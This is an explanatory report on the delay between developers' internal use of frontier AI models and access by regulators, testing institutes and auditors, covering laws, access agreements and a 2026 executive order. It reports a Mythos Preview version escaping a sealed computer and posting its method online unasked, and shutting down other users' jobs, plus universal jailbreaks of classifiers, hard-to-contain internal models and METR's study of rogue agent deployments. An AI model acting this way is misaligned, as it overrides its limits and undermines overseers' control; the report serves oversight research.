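# The delay between frontier AI inside developers and the AI tools of regulators and auditors

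## Who oversees frontier AI, and what the delay consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use a new model for their own programming and research while the public still has an older one. This is called internal deployment, and it sometimes includes research on the model's successor. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment produces none of the signals that follow a public release, because there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers trying the model.

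Oversight bodies check developers from outside, and include regulators, security agencies, government testing institutes and private auditors. They get frontier models later than the developers do. Until then, they cannot judge a new model, and they may have to do their own work, such as reading incident logs or looking for software flaws, with weaker tools than the company they are checking. Ball and Frazier wrote in *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) that developers increasingly understand what their models can do "weeks or months" before the institutions that must defend against misuse have a real chance to prepare.

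How long a particular body waits depends partly on what it can demand and what it can only ask for.

### The oversight bodies and their powers

The US government's main civilian body for testing AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The center's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, for instance in hacking or biology, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft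 and xAI are among the companies with such agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. Ball and Frazier reviewed the laws a president might use to compel testing, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on supplies for national defence, and doubted that any of them would work. The center's position is also unsettled. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it. A month later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

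Under the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, the organisations that get to use a model ahead of its general release. The order rules out any mandatory licence, so even finding out whether an unreleased model is covered depends on its developer coming forward. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the process to catch a mistake.

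In Britain the equivalent of CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It too has relied on developers' consent, and developers have sometimes given it extensive access. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any subject), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. UK AISI also tested Mythos, an Anthropic model withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Ball and Frazier, the institute found that Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step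 attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing requests with legal requirements. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained enforcement powers over the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the office evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, and lets the Commission require access to the model for that purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to cover source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also have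 the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's bulletin, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue fails. Providers must also tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will belong to this top class, which gives the office early notice.

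American states can require frontier AI developers to submit reports. California's SB 53 requires them to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, send the state quarterly summaries of those assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Kwon and Casper found that both laws require summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and that neither provides for independent verification of what companies submit.

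The federal government also demands incident reports, though its requirements are weaker. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications through a live State Department website. In response, a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force regards this as a national security obligation but specified no penalty for companies that ignore it. More detailed federal guidance on preserving evidence and reconstructing what an AI agent did followed within days, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that it is voluntary. An incident report does not give an agency access to the model, so the agency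 may be unable to reproduce what happened.

Private evaluators have no legal powers. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Both see unreleased models and internal documents only when a developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these arrangements as custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of an assessment, and whether its results are made public, according to the paper. A willing developer can still give evaluators extensive access. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

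### Testing access and working access

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in 2026 that his agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, this could mean, among other things, using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or getting one for security testing of classified networks. The most important distinction for oversight is between testing access, which is permission to examine a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, and working access, which is permission to use the model as a tool for one's own job.

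A body can have access to a model for testing without being able to use it for its other work. In an invented example, a testing institute gets three weeks with an unreleased model, and its staff run hacking exercises on it in a sealed network. In the second week a hospital reports a break-in, and another team at the institute wants the model's help reading the hospital's server logs. The agreement with the developer covers only evaluation, and the logs may not leave the government's network, so that team uses the older model it already has while colleagues measure how well the new one does this kind of task. Conversely, a state regulator with an ordinary subscription to a released model can have it summarise a thousand pages of company filings, but cannot study the model with its safeguards removed or find out how the developer trained it.

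The June executive order covers the two kinds of access separately. The 30-day window is in the part on assessing frontier models, and access under it is subject to confidentiality and use requirements. A separate passage directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Under that passage, the models are used for defence, and no one needs to evaluate them.

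Under the EU's implementing regulation, access to a model must suit the objectives of the evaluation. The AI Office, which has the strongest powers over developers, can demand a model's weights for that purpose, but nothing in those rules entitles it to keep the model for other work, such as reading another company's documents or planning its next inspection. For that work, it has to buy access like any other customer.

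### Counting the days

The delay is the time from a model's first use inside its developer to its first use by a given oversight body for a given task. The definition specifies both the body and the task because the same model may reach CAISI's testers early but never reach a state regulator, and within a single agency the testers may have it months before the analysts do.

Up to five things have to happen before an official can use a new model for daily work, usually in this order:

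1. Internal deployment. The developer's staff use the model and nobody outside has it. Outsiders often cannot tell when this period began, because, as Kwon and Casper note, regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist. Developers also keep changing those systems, so the first day can be hard to fix even from the inside.
2. Negotiation of access. The developer and the body settle who may see the model, for how long and under what conditions. In the EU, a formal decision with a deadline can take the place of agreement.
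3. Security authorisation. Officials check that the service is safe enough to hold government data. For cloud services used by US federal agencies, the programme that does this is FedRAMP.
4. Clearance of staff. People who will use the model on classified material, or run classified tests on it, need security clearances.
5. Learning to use the tool. Staff find out what the model does well and where it goes wrong, then fit it into their procedures.

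These periods can overlap, so the delay is often shorter than the five added together. For instance, an agency can clear staff while it waits for authorisation. Testers may also skip a stage. If they use only made-up problems and no government data, they may not need a FedRAMP authorisation.

The following timetable uses invented numbers for a single model and a single agency that both tests models and wants to use them.

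| Day | Event | Days after public release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's staff start using the model | −60 |
| 40 | Government testing starts | −20 |
| 60 | The developer releases the model to the public | 0 |
| 95 | The model receives federal security authorisation | 35 |
| 140 | The agency's analysts start using it routinely | 80 |

The testing delay is 40 days and the working delay is 140. The working delay consists of 60 days before the public release, 35 between release and authorisation, and 45 between authorisation and routine use. If a new law gave testers access on day 0, the testing delay would fall to zero, but analysts would still wait 140 days. Faster authorisation would shorten the analysts' wait without affecting the testers. The delay also depends on the task. An analyst who tries the public version on published documents on day 60 has a 60-day delay for that task,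 even though analysts can't use the model on confidential files until day 140.

A delay in days is different from a capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the best model a developer uses and the best model an oversight body can use at the same moment. Suppose the developer in the example starts using a successor on day 100. When the agency's analysts begin work on day 140, the delay for the first model ends, but a gap remains because the developer has been using a better model for 40 days. Without a successor, the same delay would have ended with no gap. Before day 140, the size of the gap depends on what the analysts already had. It may be small if the new model is only slightly better than their old one, or if a rival company sells them something nearly as good. The faster models improve, the larger the gap that a delay of a given length is likely to produce.

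The delay can also be measured from a model's public release, in which case it can be negative. In the timetable, government testing begins 20 days before the public gets the model, so the delay is minus 20 days. Both positive and negative delays occur in practice. Defense One reported that federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through the company's FedRAMP-authorised service only after the public release in July 2026. The NSA, by contrast, was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, including to test the defences of US military networks, although Anthropic had withheld the first version from the public. A delay measured from first internal use cannot be negative. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development.

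## Models used inside the developer before anyone outside sees them

A developer has a working model well before it releases a product. Before release, staff continue to test and train the model and build its filters. They also use it to write code, analyse experiments and generate training data for later models. The delay for everyone outside the company starts on the first day of this work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them.

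The internal version can differ from the one outsiders later get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. An outside tester who examines the finished product may never see the model with the permissions it had inside the company. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by their tasks, such as AI research or maintaining the company's infrastructure, so their definition also covers models the public can buy.

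### How long the interval lasts

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff first got an early version on February 24, 2026, after a small group had spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, and gave it to selected partners for defensive security work.

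For most other models at least one of the dates is missing.

| Model | First internal use | First outside testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not public | At least three weeks before release | August 7, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Before April 7, 2026; exact date unclear | April 7, 2026, to selected partners only |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before June 9, 2026; exact date unclear | Before June 9, 2026; exact date unclear | June 9, 2026; Mythos 5 to trusted partners, Fable 5 to the public |
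| GPT-6 Astra | Probably by August 14, 2026; exact date unclear | Unclear | After August 14, 2026 |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By August 14, 2026; exact date unclear | Unclear | None planned as of August 2026 |

The three-week figure for GPT-5 comes from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Delaney and colleagues compare it with the roughly six months that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before launch, and conclude that the internal period has become shorter. The comparison is weak because three weeks is how long METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to GPT-5. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer.

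The 42 days for Mythos Preview also understate how long most people waited. People outside the partner programme got a comparable model only when Fable 5 was released, 105 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. Even then, they did not get all of that model's abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or building frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. An agency that subscribes to Fable 5 to look for software flaws would get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without that restriction.

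Safety concerns can lengthen the time between a model's first use inside the developer and its release. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Stronger models that may stay inside

Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, in its August 2026 risk report. Axios reported that staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company said it was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6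 to Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models.

By November, reports described a much larger gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal, and others whether to train new ones at all.

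An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

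Neither reply disputes that the stronger models exist, and some of their results are public. Mills points out that a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. But there is no measurement of how much stronger these models are. The anonymous sources gave no test scores, and a proof in number theory is a poor guide to how much better the same model would be at other tasks, such as reconstructing a break-in from server logs.

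The interval may also matter more now because the models do AI research during it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't mean that research sped up by the same proportion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the company's August risk report, AI had made internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Charnock and colleagues cite a much higher figure from Anthropic, a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from using Mythos Preview. Both figures can be right if researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to run.

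Outsiders can't check such figures by testing the released models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026.

Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that companies would release less. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most expensive workers, and a model that can do part of their job helps the leading company extend its lead. Selling that model also lets competitors use it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found similar expectations among the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, though the expectations of so few people are weak evidence of what companies will do. Half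 expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. One participant thought that companies would keep their best model for themselves and sell smaller models trained to imitate it. Others described pressures to release, such as the need for revenue and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

### Reasons to hold a model back, and the risks of doing so

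Developers have good reasons not to hand over a model as soon as it works. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic had not finished the safeguards it wanted for a general release. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues explain that competitors can use details about an internal model to work out that a company has started a new training run, or how it divides its computing power between research and customers. News that one company has moved more computing power to internal research might also push its rivals to do the same. A published description of internal monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it.

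Security is also an argument for limiting access to an internal model, which may be worth more to a thief than anything the company sells. But Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from protecting these models properly, because measures such as cutting development machines off from the internet cost money and slow the work.

In its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR objected to safety policies that focus on testing models just before public release. As Longterm Wiki summarises the argument, someone could steal a model before its release, staff could misuse it, or it could pursue goals nobody intended. METR wanted companies to test earlier in development, forecast what their models would be able to do, and monitor internal use.

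Mythos Preview later provided evidence for this view. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to all the other users. The 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions. The automated tests reproduced those sessions poorly.

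Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them internally. But the same record is the best argument for a period of internal use, because staff found faults that the tests had missed, Anthropic changed the training several times in response, and it saw no comparably severe behaviour in the final version. Whether the period is worth its risks depends largely on how closely the company monitors the model.

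Companies have not always monitored internal use of their models closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the risk report disclosing this lapse also disclosed an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has since tightened its controls. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it describes pausing some higher-risk training of pre-release models for several weeks and extending its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

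The broadest outside look at internal models so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the strongest models they used internally and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against serious countermeasures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

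### What the law requires developers to report

Kwon and Casper examined the laws on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026 and identified three gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed points in time, and regulators' lack of independent information.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from it, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview would probably have counted as extensive once the company opened the model to staff in general, but it is harder to say whether a trial by a few dozen engineers would. Both laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a developer doesn't have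 to publish the transparency report on a new model until it does that.

In Europe it is less clear that the rules apply. The AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and a purely internal model might seem to fall outside that definition. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would be covered. Under one of the Act's recitals, a provider that builds its model into an AI system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market, and putting into service includes the provider's "own use". Regulators had not tested this reading. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that, if this reading is right, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way of complying with the Act, must assess whether their internal models can automate AI research.

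Assessments and reports made at fixed times can become outdated because internal models keep changing. A company can assess a model in January, train it further on the company's own code, connect it to new tools, and have a considerably more capable system by March. Regulators who rely on the quarterly summaries under the two state laws may not learn of such changes for weeks. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to limited release in 42 days, less than half of a quarter, so these regulators could have heard about the model after the public did. Published reports can also lag. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and the company published its assessment of Mythos Preview only on April 7.

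The EU Code handles change better because signatories must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools or more computing power to run on. But the company decides which changes are material, and it might judge each small change immaterial even when they add up to a large one.

The lack of information is the hardest of the three to fix. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company and then demands the details. With internal models, it may need details such as the computing power used in training to find out whether the law applies. New York eases this by making large developers register and renew every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California has no register, but it protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks and requires companies to give them an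 anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

The EU Code requires the most detail. A signatory's model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. Kwon and Casper object that the report is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. If the AI Act covers internal models, its duty to notify the Commission of a top-class model still in development narrows this gap, since the office would at least know that the model exists.

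### Proposals for disclosure

Delaney and colleagues propose tying reporting to changes in risk. Their rule would cover a system if it posed a higher risk than anything the developer had released, because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a new kind of training that made misalignment harder to rule out. If the system undermined the company's previous argument that its internal use was safe, the company would have to send the regulator a new argument within 14 days. Quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview by about March 10, four weeks before it announced the model.

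Each report would cover misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by employees. For both, the developer would have to show whether the model or person had the means to cause harm, a motive, and an opportunity to do it undetected. The material on employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the company's defences against insiders would be useful to a malicious employee.

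Charnock and colleagues would have companies report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first, with a general summary for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted evaluators. They name four disclosures as priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in the areas that matter
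- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The second would give oversight bodies a regular account, which they now lack, of how far the company's internal models are ahead of the ones everyone else can use. The extra work seems manageable, since developers already produce much of this material for their published system cards and for the confidential summaries that the state laws require. But frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports or interpret "significant change" narrowly.

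Other proposals would give governments information earlier or let them check it. Stix and colleagues want companies to write a system card before they deploy a model internally and to share it with selected government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return. Kwon and Casper discuss rules that would apply whenever a model does important work or has access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls that use. They also consider inspections and point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities.

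A regulator that receives only a written report has to trust it, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can examine the models. METR designed its February exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round, from August to October 2026, and sets out how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, its control over its agents and the acceleration of its research.

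The first round depended on the companies' goodwill. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact their own non-public information. Until a company approved the use of that information, it could also withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

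## Agreements and laws that let governments test models before release

METR could examine the companies' internal models in February 2026 because the companies agreed. Government testers in the United States and Britain also depend on developers' agreement, although since June 2026 the White House has pressed harder for access than its written rules suggest. The EU can legally require a developer to provide access to a model, but it does not make companies wait for a test before release.

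### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

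The agreements remained in place under Donald Trump. The institute continued to test models, although observers had expected it to move from AI safety to AI acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement mentions no minimum notice before a release and no penalty for a company that stops cooperating.

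Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do related research with the developer. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model might refuse to write an attack on a piece of software, and testers would not learn whether it could write one for someone who got around the refusal. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, partly through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which helps when the right answer to a test question is secret.

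By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement does not break down the total by developer, subject or date, so outsiders can't tell how many of the tests came early enough to influence a release. Some may have been tests of Chinese models that were already public, since CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again in May 2026. CAISI's mandate gives a better idea of the subjects. NIST lists hacking, biological security and chemical weapons as the risks CAISI should concentrate on, along with backdoors and other weaknesses in the systems of adversary countries. It does not list the risk that a model would evade its overseers or speed up AI research, which are among the main concerns about internal deployment.

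### What the June 2026 executive order sets up

Four weeks after CAISI's announcement, President Trump signed the executive order on AI innovation and security, number 14409. Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to set up a second route to early access. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The process has five steps:

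1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the score above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They share results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.
2. The NSA director decides whether a given model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others.
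3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by its own insiders.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

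The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Companies have no say in the designation. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", which rests on a test the developer can neither see nor contest. The label has little effect by itself because the order attaches no duties to it. Without the company's help, the NSA can apply it only once a model is available to customers.

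The government's 30-day period is counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, not forward from internal deployment, so the developer's staff may already have been using the model for a long time when it starts. If the order had been in force for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which partners got 42 days after the company's staff, the period would have started 12 days after the first internal use. It would never have started for Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so going by the text of the order, a company that offered access for three days would be taking part.

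An earlier version of the order had a 90-day window, which would have covered more of the time a model is used internally before release. For Mythos Preview, the window would have started on January 7, before Anthropic's staff had the model. Trump rejected that version hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases. Sacks has a point, because developers already spend weeks testing a finished model and building its safeguards, and the government can use the same weeks. A 90-day window would often have forced a company to either hand over an unfinished model or delay releasing a finished one.

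The order doesn't say who qualifies as a trusted partner either. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, since this status decides which hospitals, banks and utilities can use the strongest models for defence. It also proposes that research centres with long-standing government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's standards from outside. These centres don't depend on money from the developers and already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time, and this could be a serious problem with at most 30 days available.

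### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

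US Senator Ted Budd asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American companies about security flaws in Chinese models.

The one known exception to the halt is a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI finished on July 8 and NIST put on its website. By November, according to ABC News, Congress had been asking for months why the center's safety reports had stopped. The findings on unreleased American models stay inside the government. Oversight bodies without early access of their own, such as state regulators, could otherwise have read CAISI's assessments of new models, but now have to rely on the developers' assessments.

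Three senior CAISI officials were to transfer to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, according to the October news report that Reuters relayed. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and with no published reports, outsiders would have difficulty noticing if the findings changed.

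### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On August 4, officials went through it in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. She could not tell whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside researchers and experts, or something else. It was also not entirely clear whether the document was final, since some attendees suggested a further event to discuss it.

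The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a list of hacking tasks that the NSA considers dangerous would help attackers. These reasons don't explain why the administration has withheld other details, such as how long testers get, how the government chooses partners, and what it does when it finds a problem. Other oversight bodies need these details to judge how far they can rely on a model having gone through the process.

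The framework largely doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it is an invitation to American developers and the best open-weight models come from China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published 22 days later, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That put it about four months behind a commercial American model, and it was also behind Mythos Preview. If a later Chinese model reaches the level of Mythos Preview and its developer publishes the weights, the US government will get it on the same day as everyone else, and no agency will be able to withdraw it.

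### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened in a release before the framework was in place. In late June 2026, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

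OpenAI reluctantly complied, opening a limited preview on June 26 and sharing the participants' names with the government. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad release, which followed the next day.

The episode delayed the public launch by 13 days. OpenAI's own staff did not have to wait, so the agencies' lag behind the developer did not shrink. But the agencies gained time before the public, including potential attackers, could use the model. Under the order's rules, a partner stage like this one adds to the 30-day window, because the window ends when the first partners get the model. With the full window and a 13-day partner stage, testers could start up to 43 days before the public release.

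OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before June 12, and the White House had been able to preview what the model could do. It is not public how much of the preview was testing rather than demonstrations and briefings by OpenAI.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House's formal position, set out in Section 3 of the order, is that the order does not create a licensing system, which would bar companies from releasing products without government permission. A company can refuse to take part in the framework without violating the order. Axios' source similarly said that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do and was not suddenly becoming stricter.

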